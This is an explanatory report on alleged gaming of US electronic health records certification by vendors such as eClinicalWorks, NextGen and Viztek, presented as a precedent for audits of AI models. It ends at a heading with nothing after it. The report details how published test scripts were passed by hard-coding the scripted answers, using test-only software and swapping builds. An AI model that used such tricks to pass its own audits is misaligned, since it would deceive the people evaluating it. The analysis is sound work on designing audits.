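# Why third-party certification of software capabilities gets gamed: the health records cases and their lessons for AI audits

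## What was certified, by whom, and why did the certificate matter so much?

In third-party certification, a body independent of a product's maker and its buyer checks the product against written criteria and vouches for the result. It suits products whose quality a buyer cannot easily judge, and in the United States it covers goods as different as water-saving fittings and voting machines. In 2010 the federal government extended it to electronic health records (EHRs), the software clinicians use to record and order care and to exchange patient information. The government had promised to pay doctors and hospitals for using such software and wanted some assurance about what it was paying for. Several large vendors were later accused of passing the tests with products that lacked the tested functions, and most of those cases ended in settlements without a finding of liability. The EHR programme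 is a useful precedent for proposals to certify or audit AI models, which would create a similar relationship between developers, testers and the public.

Several parties share the work of certification. A rule-maker writes the criteria. An accreditor examines the firms that want to do the testing and approves those it finds competent. A testing laboratory tests the product and records the results. A certification body then judges whether the results meet the criteria and, if they do, issues the certificate. The buyer relies on the certificate, usually without having seen any of these steps.

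### The parties in the health records programme

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act became law on 17 February 2009. It put the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, in charge of the certification programme. ONC writes the criteria and approves the test procedures, but leaves testing and certification to private firms that it authorises (ONC, 2017).

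The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, approved the testing laboratories through its laboratory accreditation programme. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, approved the certification bodies, though certifiers may now use other accreditors. Each accreditor worked from an international standard. Accredited laboratories and certifiers still needed ONC's authorisation, which they had to renew every three years.

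ONC explained this structure in *Establishment of the Permanent Certification Program for Health Information Technology* (2011), the rule that made the programme permanent. ONC thought private accreditors could keep up with a changing market better than it could itself. One commenter doubted that the market could sustain the certifiers and suggested that ONC pay for all testing and certification. ONC replied that it would be wrong to enter a market that private firms were willing to serve, and pointed out that five had already joined the earlier temporary programme.

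Under that temporary programme, a single firm tested and certified each product. The permanent programme separated the two jobs because ONC expected this to make certification "more transparent and demanding". But ONC still allowed one firm to hold both authorisations, noting that vendors might save money by using the same firm twice. ONC's *Certification Bodies & Testing Laboratories*, a web page from October 2012, lists four firms in both roles: the Certification Commission for Health Information Technology (CCHIT), Drummond Group, ICSA Laboratories and InfoGard. Only two other firms were listed, one for testing and one for certification. ONC required a "firewall" between the two groups inside a firm that did both, and relied on the impartiality rules that came with accreditation to maintain it. Even so, when a vendor used one firm for both jobs, the tester's colleagues reviewed the test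 results.

### Who chose the testers, and who paid them

The vendor chose and paid the certifier. SLI Compliance now both tests and certifies software, and its *ONC ACB Certification Program Manual* (2025) says the federal scheme "allows the health IT system developer and vendor to engage SLI". Drummond Group's *How to Choose the Best Health IT Testing and Certification Partner* is marketing aimed at the same customers, and advises them to look for a firm that is an "organizational fit".

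When Drummond opened in September 2010, it charged $19,500 to test a complete EHR remotely and $23,500 plus travel to test one on site, and it required half the fee before scheduling a test, according to Health Data Management's *EHR Certifier Open for Business*. ONC had a higher estimate of $30,000 to $50,000 for testing and certifying a complete EHR, a range it took from CCHIT's testimony. ONC declined to cap the fees. It expected several certifiers to compete for market share, which would lower prices, and it assumed they would also bill vendors for the cost of checking products after certification.

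However, the fee rules required a certifier to give a refund only where its own conduct had kept a certification from completion, so it could keep its fee even if the vendor's product failed. Its future income did depend on vendors choosing it over a rival, or coming back to it when the criteria changed. In 2010, a CCHIT spokesperson explained to Health Data Management why CCHIT was taking longer than Drummond to open for business: "We want the vendors to be successful the first time out." The remark is innocent enough, since CCHIT was using the time to try out new test steps, but it leaves little doubt that the certifiers saw the vendors as their customers.

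### From application to certificate

In 2013, a vendor with a record system for doctors' offices first had to decide what to certify. It could seek a certificate for a "complete EHR" or for a module that covered only some of ONC's certification criteria. Each criterion was a function that certified software had to have, such as sending prescriptions with standard drug codes. *Complaint for Violation of the False Claims Act*, Wilson's suit against her former employer, the vendor Viztek, counted 59 criteria in the set then in force, some of them optional.

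Before testing, ONC publishes a script for each criterion, with a step-by-step procedure and test data. It had two reasons for publishing the scripts in advance. It considered whether the public had been able to comment on a test procedure when deciding whether to approve it, and it wanted results so uniform that no product would pass at one laboratory and fail at another. The drawback was that a vendor could read beforehand every step it would have to perform.

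On test day, the vendor takes the product through those steps while a proctor from the laboratory watches, often by remote video. The certification body then receives the laboratory's results and the vendor's attestation, a signed statement that the product meets the criteria in full, including the parts that nobody tests.

Certification depends on the vendor's own attestation more than an outsider might expect. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, filed against the vendor eClinicalWorks, describes the test as a "snapshot" of the product's capabilities on "certain pre-disclosed test cases". Wilson likewise writes that the scripts test representative aspects of a criterion, and that the certification body relies on the vendor's accuracy and good faith for the rest. These are accusers' accounts, and they seem to conflict with the 2011 rule, in which ONC listed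 among its grounds for approving a test procedure whether it "assesses all required capabilities". But both can be true, because a script can cover every required capability and still test each one on only a handful of cases.

If the results and the attestation are in order, the certification body issues the certificate. The eClinicalWorks attestation form is dated 17 April 2013, and the certificate is dated 24 July, fourteen weeks later. Certifiers report new certificates to ONC every week, and ONC adds the products to a public register, the Certified Health IT Product List. Clinicians get the identification number that goes into a claim for payment from this register.

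The certification body is also responsible for surveillance, which means checking products after certifying them. ONC asked for a plan and results each year, and wanted certifiers to find out whether products worked in clinics as they had in the test. One of its examples was the warning a doctor should see when prescribing a drug to which the patient is allergic. A certifier might enter test data at a working site and, if no warning appeared, find out whether the software was at fault or somebody had switched the alerts off. A bad result had no automatic consequence. ONC left a procedure for withdrawing certificates out of the 2011 rule because it wanted to see some surveillance results first, and it strengthened its powers only later.

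Certificates also went out of date. ONC issued the criteria in editions, to keep pace with what the payment programme required of clinicians. The 2011 Edition, final in July 2010, accompanied Stage 1 of the payments, and the 2014 Edition, published in September 2012, accompanied Stage 2. A vendor had to certify its product again for the new edition so that its customers could keep collecting payments. In 2015 every clinician in the programme needed software certified to the 2014 Edition, and in 2016 and 2017 they could use software certified to either the 2014 or the 2015 Edition.

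Before the 2015 Edition, vendors had to demonstrate each criterion against a script, with some allowance for software that had not changed since its last test. The 2015 Edition moved certain criteria to attestation alone, according to *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC*, a 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia in a whistleblower's case. For these criteria, the vendor declares that its product conforms, and the certification body has to accept the declaration.

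### What the certificate was worth

Certification is voluntary under the HITECH Act, and a vendor could lawfully sell software without it, but federal incentive payments gave vendors a strong commercial reason to certify. Through a program known as Meaningful Use, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, paid clinicians to adopt EHRs. A clinician could receive up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid. To qualify, clinicians had to use certified software, meet a set of targets (in Stage 1, fifteen core objectives and five more from a menu of ten) and attest to both every year. Hospitals had their own incentive payments. In 2015, Medicare also began to reduce its ordinary payments to clinicians who were not meaningful users of certified software.

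Those sums were far larger than the certifiers' fees. A practice of ten doctors could collect up to $437,200 from Medicare, and one certificate covered every practice that bought the product. The vendor had paid perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 for that certificate, on top of the cost of building the software. Customers of a vendor without a certificate would have to give up the Medicare money.

*Cost of New CCHIT EHR Certifications*, a 2009 post on the trade blog Healthcare IT Today, reported that most buyers simply wanted to be sure of the stimulus money, and predicted that most doctors would neither know nor care which type of certificate a product had. That is one blogger's impression, but ONC similarly predicted in its 2011 rule that vendors would seek certification because their customers could not be paid without it. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia wrote in the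 Permenter order that uncertified EHR software is not "broadly marketable". eClinicalWorks disputes this and points to exemptions that let some clinicians take part in federal programmes without certified software. Those exemptions might support a niche product, but they would hardly support a company that wanted to sell to doctors across the country.

Certification still affects clinicians' pay, although Medicare's incentive payments ended after 2016. Medicare now raises or lowers clinicians' fees according to a performance score, and between 25 and 30 per cent of that score is available only to those who attest to using certified software.

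### Why a vendor answers for its customers' claims

The government and the whistleblowers used the False Claims Act, which imposes civil liability on anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment to the government or causes someone else to present one. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard of it, and the government need not prove a specific intent to defraud. The falsehood must be material, meaning that it could influence the payment. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person can bring a case on the government's behalf, known as a whistleblower suit. The complaint stays under seal for at least sixty days while the government investigates and decides whether to join, and the whistleblower receives a share of any money recovered.

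An EHR vendor's customers claim the incentive payments from Medicare; the vendor itself submits no claims. A doctor who finds the product on ONC's register and attests to using certified software is telling the truth as far as he or she knows, and CMS's own rules recognised that doctors rely on the certificate in this way. Such a doctor has not "knowingly" made a false claim. The vendor's liability comes from the False Claims Act's provision on causing someone else to present one. On the government's theory, the vendor attests falsely to the certification body, which issues a certificate it would otherwise have refused; the doctor relies on the certificate to claim the payment; and CMS pays money it did not owe. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2023), against the vendor NextGen, alleges that the company "knowingly caused" its customers to attest falsely.

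In the eClinicalWorks complaint, the department argued that the payments depended on software that really met the criteria, and that if the vendor had admitted the shortfall, it would have had no certificate and its customers would have received no money. This responds to a possible objection that the doctor's statement was literally true because the software did hold a certificate, so there was no false claim for anyone to cause. Neither case tested the department's argument at trial, because it filed both complaints only for the purpose of settlement.

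A vendor's damages are based on the government's loss, which is the total that all its customers collected from the government, however little the vendor charged them. In Permenter, the whistleblowers rely on one estimate that the government made up to $388 million in payments it should not have made, before any tripling of damages. eClinicalWorks contests the claim.

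## How did vendors pass tests for functions their software lacked?

The vendors in these cases held certificates for functions that their software allegedly lacked. They passed the tests in different ways, and a check that exposes one method may miss another. None of the vendors admitted to a false certification when settling, so most of the evidence consists of allegations by the Department of Justice. Those allegations have some support from the companies' internal messages, but the department chose which messages to quote.

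### Typing in the answers

eClinicalWorks settled in 2017 for $155 million, and the central allegation against it concerned a set of drug codes called RxNorm. One medicine can have several names and come in many strengths and forms, so a doctor's computer and a pharmacy's need a common way to identify exactly what the doctor ordered. RxNorm, which the US National Library of Medicine publishes, gives each combination of drug, formulation and dosage its own code. ONC's *Electronic prescribing* (2025), a guide to the certification criterion, still lists it among the required standards.

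When a doctor picks a drug in software that meets the criterion, the program looks up the drug's code in the full RxNorm database and sends it to the pharmacy with the prescription. eClinicalWorks attested in 2013 that its product worked this way. The Department of Justice alleges that it did not. According to the department, the company read the public test script for electronic prescribing, found the sixteen drugs it would have to prescribe, and typed their codes directly into the software before the test, a practice the department calls hard-coding. When the tester followed the script, the sixteen codes appeared just as they would have in software that could look up any code in the database. The certification body issued a certificate for a complete EHR in July 2013.

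In May 2015, the certification body re-tested the product's handling of RxNorm as part of its surveillance, and the product passed again with the same sixteen codes. It still did not send RxNorm codes from doctors' offices. According to the Department of Justice, eClinicalWorks knew beforehand that the re-test would follow the original protocol and use the same drugs. A prescription for any other drug would have shown the problem.

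In December 2016, after learning of the government's investigation, eClinicalWorks admitted to the health department that it had not included RxNorm codes in prescriptions before August 2016, three years after it received the certificate. The admission supports the claim that the function was missing. It does not establish why the company had typed in the sixteen codes, although it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a list that matched the test script exactly. By November 2016, 39,480 clinicians who used the software had submitted attestations to the incentive programme.

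Doctors had little chance of noticing that the software wasn't sending RxNorm codes, because their prescriptions still reached the pharmacy. The software instead sent identifiers belonging to its business partners, or National Drug Codes, a separate federal coding system. Some of the National Drug Codes were wrong. A business partner warned eClinicalWorks in 2014 and 2015 that it was sending prescriptions in which the written description of the drug did not match the code. The Department of Justice acknowledges that other vendors had the same problem. eClinicalWorks warned in a March 2016 safety notice that a pharmacy might dispense the wrong drug, strength or form.

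Two other vocabularies caused similar problems. LOINC is a set of codes for laboratory tests and observations, and certified software had to use it when finding educational material for patients. eClinicalWorks searched by test name instead. In February 2014, an employee wondered whether to ask the certification body if the product could still meet the criteria without LOINC codes, and a colleague confirmed that the product did not transmit them. The company disclosed this to the health department in November 2016. In January 2017, it disclosed that in certain situations the product did not transmit codes from SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for diagnoses and other clinical terms.

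Codes of this kind come up in all the cases against vendors, and support for them is unusually easy to fake. The criterion covers every entry in a large vocabulary, but the scripted test leaves time to check only a few. A vendor that knows which entries will be tested can skip the laborious work of connecting the product to the whole vocabulary and keeping the connection accurate.

#### Faults outside the rigged test

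The Department of Justice listed further faults in functions that eClinicalWorks had certified, but it did not accuse the company of using hard-coding to pass the tests for those functions. The department blamed poor engineering for many of these faults. The company allegedly released software without enough testing and left customers to find the bugs. It also lacked reliable version control, so a fault it had fixed in one version could reappear in a later one.

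One of these faults was in the audit log, the record of what users do in a patient's chart. The log sometimes showed that a doctor had ordered a scan when the doctor had only modified an existing order, and it did not reliably record deletions. The department alleges that eClinicalWorks knew of such errors as early as 2009. Anyone using the log to find out what had happened to a patient, perhaps after an injury, could reach the wrong conclusion.

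The software also displayed scan orders unreliably. If a doctor had not linked an order to an assessment of the patient, it could be missing from the places where staff would look to follow it up. Orders that a doctor had deleted sometimes still appeared as current. A patient could therefore miss a scan or have an unnecessary one.

eClinicalWorks's software was supposed to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. But when a doctor customised a drug's strength or formulation, the program removed the code that the interaction check depended on, so the check did not run. The doctor would see no warning and might reasonably assume that the combination was safe. The company told its customers about the problem in March 2016.

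eClinicalWorks's software may have lacked bulk export for a different reason. The 2014 Edition required software to export summaries for all of a practice's patients in a single action, which a practice needs to switch vendors. One employee wrote that he did not think the company wanted "to make it easy to extract tons of patient data". If a transfer failed, the new system could lack part of a patient's history.

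The certification body did find the export problem, in spring 2015, at about the time it passed the same product on drug codes. The export problem may have been easier to catch because customers could see it. A doctor would not notice a code missing from a message to a pharmacy, but a practice knows when it cannot export its records, and at least one customer had been pressing eClinicalWorks about exports during 2014.

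#### Greenway's altered test software

Greenway Health, a Florida vendor, settled for $57.25 million in 2019 over its product Prime Suite. The Department of Justice's press release, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*, refers to Greenway "modifying its test-run software" to deceive the certifier, but doesn't explain the modification. According to McDermott Will & Emery, a law firm that analysed the government's complaint, the department alleged that Greenway hard-coded the software to pass the public scripts for both RxNorm and SNOMED CT. If so, Greenway used essentially the same method as in the eClinicalWorks case, applied to two vocabularies.

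Prosecutors differed slightly on how much was missing from Greenway's product. According to the national press release, the product did not incorporate the standard terminology. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *Electronic Health Records Developer To Pay Second Largest Recovery*, on the same settlement, states that the product did not "fully" incorporate it, and McDermott Will & Emery also report a claim of incomplete use. The weaker version is safer to rely on. Greenway allegedly wanted to be among the first vendors with a product certified to the 2014 Edition. It settled without admitting liability.

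The US attorney for Vermont warned that the software had put patients at risk of inaccurate prescriptions and had kept doctors from seeing full medical histories. But she could not point to any case in which a patient had been harmed, the Associated Press (2019) reported.

Greenway and eClinicalWorks also faced claims that their software miscounted doctors' performance against the targets they had to meet for payment. One target was the share of office visits after which the patient received a written summary. The Department of Justice alleges that eClinicalWorks counted patients instead of visits. If a patient came four times and received one summary, the doctor would score 25 per cent counting by visits but 100 per cent counting by patients. An auditor noticed the error at one practice in July 2012, and an eClinicalWorks employee then wrote in an internal email that the company had known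 about it "for a long time".

Customers have no reason to report a software error that works in their favour, and the Greenway case shows how a vendor's interests could coincide with theirs. According to McDermott Will & Emery's summary of the complaint, Greenway discovered its own miscount partway through a reporting year but left it in place, because correcting it would have shown customers who believed they were on course for their payments that they were not. Greenway issued a correction for the following year, but some customers received it late, and Greenway allegedly gave them incorrect calculations so that they could still collect.

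### A version built for the test

NextGen Healthcare, which settled for $31 million in 2023, allegedly demonstrated its product with the help of software that no customer would receive. NextGen's main record system had a companion product called the Knowledge Based Model (KBM), a collection of templates. Developers could change the templates much faster than the main program, but they had copied pieces of code into hundreds of them, which made errors more likely and updates hard to manage.

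According to the Department of Justice, NextGen's leaders pressed staff during 2012 and early 2013 to get the product certified to the 2014 Edition before competitors did. The main program still lacked some of the required functions, and waiting for a working version of the KBM, an add-on, would have delayed certification by more than two months. NextGen built what it needed for the test into a temporary version of the KBM. It used this version with the main program during testing in February 2013 and had its certificate by March. The product went on sale that autumn with a different version, KBM 8.3.

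Vendors could use outside software to meet a criterion if they declared it, and the certification body's questionnaire asked about any "Additional Software Used in Testing". NextGen did not mention the KBM. Its leaders reasoned that they were submitting only the main program for certification, so they could use a temporary add-on to demonstrate it. But if the certificate was going to cover only the main program, that program had to perform the functions itself, and the certifier needed to know that other software was performing them.

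Employees seem to have understood this. In messages quoted by the Department of Justice, they called the plan "smoke & mirrors", and one compared it to "faking the certification". After the test, a manager wrote: "It was always hacked to pass." These remarks are the strongest evidence in the case because nobody can now examine the temporary KBM add-on, which NextGen did not keep. The department concedes that it cannot establish exactly what the add-on did. It infers from the main program's limits that NextGen must have needed the add-on to pass, and it alleges only "upon information and belief" that the add-on could perform the scripted tasks and nothing more.

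There is better evidence of what customers received. On its own, the main program could not record a patient's problems and family history in SNOMED CT codes or create a summary for a doctor taking over the patient's care. It also lacked most of the required functions for recording vital signs and calculating body mass index. KBM 8.3 was supposed to fill these gaps, but it had not been through certification testing and had faults. It left out SNOMED CT codes or assigned the wrong ones, so a patient's record could list a condition incorrectly. It also miscalculated body mass index and made mistakes converting young children's percentiles, which doctors use to judge whether a child is growing normally.

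NextGen had concealed the KBM from the certifier, but its customers needed KBM 8.3 to perform functions that the certificate credited to the main program. Staff worried about what would happen if the company did not make this clear to customers, but doing so would have amounted to admitting that the main program did not deserve its certificate. The Department of Justice alleges that NextGen told customers the main program was complete.

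#### Inherited certification

The certificate then passed to later versions of the product. Under ONC's "inherited certification", a vendor could certify an updated version without another test if it attested that its changes had not harmed the certified functions. NextGen tested version 5.8.0.77, and versions 5.8.1, 5.8.2 and 5.8.3 inherited its certificate. The Department of Justice alleges that all four versions lacked the same functions.

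The inheritance rule depended on the original certificate being sound. A vendor had to declare that it had made nothing worse, and NextGen could perhaps have truthfully said that about functions its software had never had. So one successful test in early 2013 supported incentive claims for several years. The department's case covers Medicare payments for 2014 to 2016 and Medicaid payments for 2014 to 2017.

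A NextGen spokesperson told HIT Consultant, a trade publication, that the company "denies that any of its conduct violated the law". Two clinicians who had used the software in South Carolina's prisons began the suit with *Complaint for Violation of Federal False Claims Act* (Markowitz and Ringold, 2018). They had seen the software fail in use and inferred that NextGen must have attested falsely to its certifier. That inference was weak on its own, since software can pass an honest test and still fail in a clinic, but the internal messages in the government's later complaint make it much stronger.

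### Changing the software during the test

The most elaborate allegations concern one of the smallest settlements. Viztek, a North Carolina maker of medical imaging software, had its product EXA EHR tested between August 2015 and March 2016. Konica Minolta was about to buy Viztek when testing began, and completed the purchase on 1 October 2015. Wilson, the whistleblower, managed the project and operated the computer that the tester was watching. She alleges that Viztek's president told her to get the software certified and added, "I don't care if you have to lie, beg, cheat, steal, or kill."

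Viztek could have had the tester visit its offices, but it chose to be tested remotely by screen sharing, which Wilson believed made cheating easier. Her managers sat in the room with her, out of the tester's sight, and told her what to do.

Some of the cheating she describes was hard-coding. Certified software had to record a patient's preferred language using any code in an international standard, but the test sampled only a few languages, from a list vendors could read in advance. Viztek's developers made the software work for those few. Another time, when they needed to produce a file in a particular format, they used a competitor's file that they had found among the examples on an ONC testing website. They left the competitor's name in it. Wilson raised this with her supervisor, who told her to carry on.

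Other methods depended on the tester seeing only one screen. Certified software should let a clinician view two lists of a patient's medicines side by side, such as one from a hospital and one from the family doctor, and reconcile them. According to Wilson, EXA EHR could not do this, so the developers made a screen that appeared to show both lists and loaded it in a second browser tab before the test. She switched to that tab at the right moment. The tester saw the expected result and could not tell that the software had not produced it.

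By Wilson's account, the software regularly failed test scripts, and when it did, her managers had her ask for a break and pause the shared screen. Viztek kept one or two teams of developers on call, and during the break they tried to fix several builds at once, running on different servers. When the test resumed, the screen showed whichever build had worked first. Different builds therefore passed different parts of the test, and no single build had shown that it could do everything on the certificate. Wilson also accuses the testing laboratory of letting this happen.

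In their haste, the developers made the test scripts display real patients' data, close to ten times by her count. EXA products were already in use, and the servers Viztek was using for the test held patient records.

Wilson lists eleven other mandatory functions that did not really work during testing. For example, the software could not calculate body mass index or import laboratory results electronically, and it did not reliably record how severe a patient's drug allergy was. A doctor relying on that record could mistake a life-threatening allergy for a mild one.

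The government adopted only part of this account. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Viztek and Konica Minolta, the United States contends that Viztek hard-coded EXA EHR during the testing period, falsely represented to its certifier that the product met the criteria, and so obtained its certificate fraudulently on 16 March 2016. (Wilson's complaint gives the same date, but in one place gives the year as 2014.) The agreement does not mention the second tab, the breaks, the switching of builds or the competitor's file. Those details therefore rest on Wilson's word alone, though their absence does not refute her, because a settlement needs to describe only the conduct it resolves. She was an eyewitness with specific recollections, and she stood to receive a share of any recovery.

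Konica Minolta paid $500,000 in 2020 under a settlement that contains no admission of liability. The sum may be small because the software had few customers, rather than because the government thought the cheating was minor. Damages depend on how much customers collected, and the Department of Justice refers to Viztek's "EXA EHR customer" in the singular.

### Missing functions without an alleged trick

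Practice Fusion, a San Francisco vendor, settled with the Department of Justice in 2020. The *Settlement Agreement* alleges that the company falsely told its certifier that several versions of its software fully met the 2014 Edition. Those versions allegedly could not export summaries for all of a practice's patients, did not let doctors record a patient's problems in SNOMED CT, and did not always use LOINC for laboratory results. The government did not explain how the software had passed its tests, and may not have needed to, since a false attestation was enough for its case.

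Practice Fusion allegedly disabled the export feature altogether after obtaining its certificate, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. None of the other cases includes a similar allegation. Customers who wanted their patients' data had to ask the company for it. Even a perfect certification test could not have prevented this, because the company made the change afterward; only a later check on the product in use could have caught it.

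The case against Modernizing Medicine, a Florida vendor that settled for $45 million in 2022, hardly concerns certification. The Department of Justice devoted most of its complaint to kickbacks. It also alleged that from April 2014 to July 2017 the software "did not always" let users work with the required vocabularies, such as RxNorm and SNOMED CT, and that users therefore reported inaccurate information when they claimed incentive payments. The department did not accuse the company of cheating on a test or lying to its certifier, so the problem it described might have been an ordinary defect in a product that had passed its tests honestly. The company had denied the whistleblower's allegations when the government joined the suit earlier in 2022, according to Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper.

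### What the vendors paid

The settlement amounts are a poor measure of how serious the cheating was, because every settlement except Viztek's also resolved claims about kickbacks. Practice Fusion's $145 million included more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture. The company admitted soliciting and receiving payments from an opioid manufacturer in return for using its software to influence doctors' prescribing. The Department of Justice made clear that this admission did not cover the certification claims, which remained allegations.

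Individuals also had to pay in the eClinicalWorks case. The company and three of its founders were jointly liable for $154.92 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. A developer paid $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The developer had been in charge of building the RxNorm function, and one of the project managers had submitted the final application for certification.

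Some of the alleged kickbacks bear on certification indirectly, because they affected what a doctor could learn from other customers. The Department of Justice alleges that eClinicalWorks paid users up to $500 for each clinician they referred who signed a contract, and marked users who would not speak well of the product as "not referenceable". The Department also alleges, in *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*, that NextGen gave credits, often worth as much as $10,000, to customers whose recommendation led to a sale. A doctor who doubted the certificate and asked a colleague might have been asking someone with a financial interest in recommending the product.

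| Vendor and year of settlement | Alleged technique | Functions allegedly missing or faulty | Amount | Source of the allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks, 2017 | Hard-coding the sixteen drug codes in the test script | RxNorm codes; also bulk export, audit log, scan orders and drug-interaction checks, with no hard-coding alleged | $155 million | Department of Justice |
| Greenway, 2019 | Altering the test software, reportedly by hard-coding | Full use of RxNorm and SNOMED CT | $57.25 million | Department of Justice; detail from McDermott Will & Emery |
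| Practice Fusion, 2020 | False statements to the certifier; export disabled after certification | Bulk export, SNOMED CT and LOINC | $145 million, of which $118.6 million civil | Department of Justice |
| Viztek, 2020 | Hard-coding | Unspecified 2014 Edition criteria | $500,000 | Department of Justice |
| Viztek, same settlement | Prepared browser tabs, changes of build during breaks, a competitor's file | Fourteen functions, including medication reconciliation and body mass index | As above | Wilson |
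| Modernizing Medicine, 2022 | None alleged | Consistent use of required vocabularies | $45 million | Department of Justice |
| NextGen, 2023 | Undisclosed test-only add-on; later versions inherited the certificate | SNOMED CT, care summaries, vital signs and body mass index | $31 million | Department of Justice |

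## Why did the testing laboratories not catch it?

A laboratory can miss a rigged product because its test cannot reveal the problem, or because the tester has little reason to look for one. Both seem to have happened in the health records programme. The weaknesses of the test are easier to establish, since ONC published the procedures and anyone can work out what they could detect. The evidence about the testers is limited to one whistleblower's account of one laboratory, a government audit mainly about data security, and studies of other industries in which companies pay for their own inspections.

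### What a passed test showed

A product can pass the electronic prescribing test even if its developer typed in only the sixteen drug codes in the test script, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did. A product that can look up any drug in the RxNorm vocabulary also passes, so the tester cannot tell the two apart. A pass shows that the software can put a code in the right part of a prescription message, but not whether it can handle any drug outside the script.

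If the laboratory had instead chosen the drugs at random and kept them secret until the day of the test, a single prescription would almost certainly have exposed a product with only sixteen drug codes. If the full vocabulary had 10,000 codes (a round number, for illustration), such a product would have had a 0.16 per cent chance of handling one randomly chosen drug.

Testing with randomly chosen drugs is less effective at catching software that is merely incomplete. A product that handles 90 per cent of the codes has about a 19 per cent chance (0.9^16) of getting sixteen random codes right and passing. If a product gets all sixteen right, the tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 17 per cent.

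Finding rarer faults takes far more prescriptions. If a product fails on 1 per cent of codes, its chance of getting through n random codes without an error is 0.99^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs at least 299 codes, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. The table gives the chance that a product passes without an error.

| Share of codes the software handles | One random code | Sixteen random codes | 299 random codes |
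|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.002% | practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | practically zero |
| 99% | 99% | 85% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 74% |

Testing 299 prescriptions at two minutes each would take about ten hours, and electronic prescribing was only one of the 59 criteria in the 2014 Edition. A proctor watching someone click through screens could not test on that scale, but an automated tool could. At a federal hearing in May 2014, Amit Trivedi of ICSA Labs, one of the laboratories, asked for more automation, with tools that could run more test cases, according to the HIT Policy Committee's *Certification Hearing* (2014). He also wanted "negative testing", in which the tester enters something the software should reject.

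Even a large random sample misses faults that occur only in steps the tester doesn't take. eClinicalWorks's interaction warnings failed only for drugs that a doctor had customised, so a tester who prescribed a thousand drugs in the ordinary way would never have noticed the fault. A random sample of drug codes also gives rare drugs the same weight as common ones, so the failure rate in the sample may be quite different from the one doctors experience.

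An unpredictable test would also have made the vendor's attestation more trustworthy, because a vendor that signed a false statement would have risked being caught during the test. The script was published, so the vendor knew which parts of its statement the laboratory would check.

Some of the programme's users understood how little a pass meant. Howard Hays of the Indian Health Service told the 2014 hearing that certification showed only that a developer could get past the test scripts. But John Berneike of the Utah HealthCare Institute said that practices without the skills to evaluate vendors were relying on certification instead. These practices therefore depended on the certificate more than other buyers did and were less able to see its limits.

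### Was it the same product?

A test result applies only to the version the laboratory tested. NextGen allegedly passed with an add-on that no customer received, and the certifier's main protection against this was a questionnaire that NextGen itself filled in.

Mark Shin of InfoGard, another of the laboratories, told the HIT Policy Committee hearing that most developers had used the inheritance rule over the previous two years, and that their products had changed significantly since the original tests. He warned that surveillance would not work unless certifiers repeated the tests or had some enforceable way of controlling versions.

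Before the federal programme began, CCHIT ran its own certification scheme. Alisa Ray of CCHIT told the hearing that full certification under that scheme had included confirming that products were working successfully at live sites. The federal programme adopted CCHIT's method of observing tests remotely, but left checks in clinics to the surveillance that followed certification. A laboratory that sees only a demonstration has to trust the vendor to give customers the same software.

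### Should vendors see the test in advance?

ONC developed the test cases and tools with NIST and made them public through pages such as ONC's *2014 Testing and Certification*. Vendors wanted more notice. Sarah Corley of NextGen told the 2014 hearing that test scripts should be "published well in advance", and that vendors needed eighteen months to develop software safely once all the requirements, scripts and tools were final.

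Others at the hearing had similar complaints, which makes this one harder to dismiss as self-serving, even given what the government later alleged about NextGen's own test. Mickey McGlynn, speaking for the vendors' trade association, said that documents issued late in the process had changed the requirements and forced vendors to rework their software. John Halamka of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which had put its own system through certification, repeatedly had to reschedule sessions because the official test tools were unavailable. Trivedi complained that some procedures were long, complex and open to interpretation. Having many people read a test before anyone's certificate depends on it helps to find any mistakes.

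Another reason is particular to health records software. The government wanted doctors, pharmacies and hospitals to exchange records, which requires every vendor to build to the same specification. A vendor that had to guess what the specification meant might produce software that worked well on its own but could not exchange records with other vendors' software.

These are good reasons to publish the requirements and the procedure, but not the test data. Lee Stevens of ONC told the hearing that a test method consisted of the procedure, the data and the tool. ONC could have published the procedure and the tool, along with some practice data, and had the laboratory draw new data on the day of the test. RxNorm is public, so an honest vendor would still have known everything it had to support, but not which sixteen drugs the test would use.

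New data would also have made some of the other alleged tricks harder. Viztek allegedly faked two medicine lists in a second browser tab, and Wilson notes that vendors received those lists before the test. If the tester had supplied different medicines on the day, the prepared screen would have shown the wrong ones, and the developers would have had to rebuild it during a break. New data might also have exposed NextGen's temporary add-on if it could do only the scripted tasks, as the government believed. If the add-on really worked, the laboratory would have needed to check what software was running.

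Secret test data would also have caused problems. ONC wanted a product to get the same result at every laboratory, and small random samples cannot guarantee that for imperfect software. A product that handles 90 per cent of codes might pass at one laboratory and fail at the next through luck alone. Larger samples reduce the role of luck, but if no errors are allowed, a product that handles 99.9 per cent of codes would fail a test of 299 codes about one time in four. The laboratory would have to decide in advance how many errors to tolerate, which is uncomfortable to put in writing for a function such as drug codes, where one error can matter.

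A laboratory would also need new hidden data for every test, because reusing the data would reveal a little more of it to each vendor. Replacing drug codes is easy, because a computer can pick them from a public list. But a realistic patient history takes an expert to write, so replacing one after every test would be expensive.

### What the inspector general found

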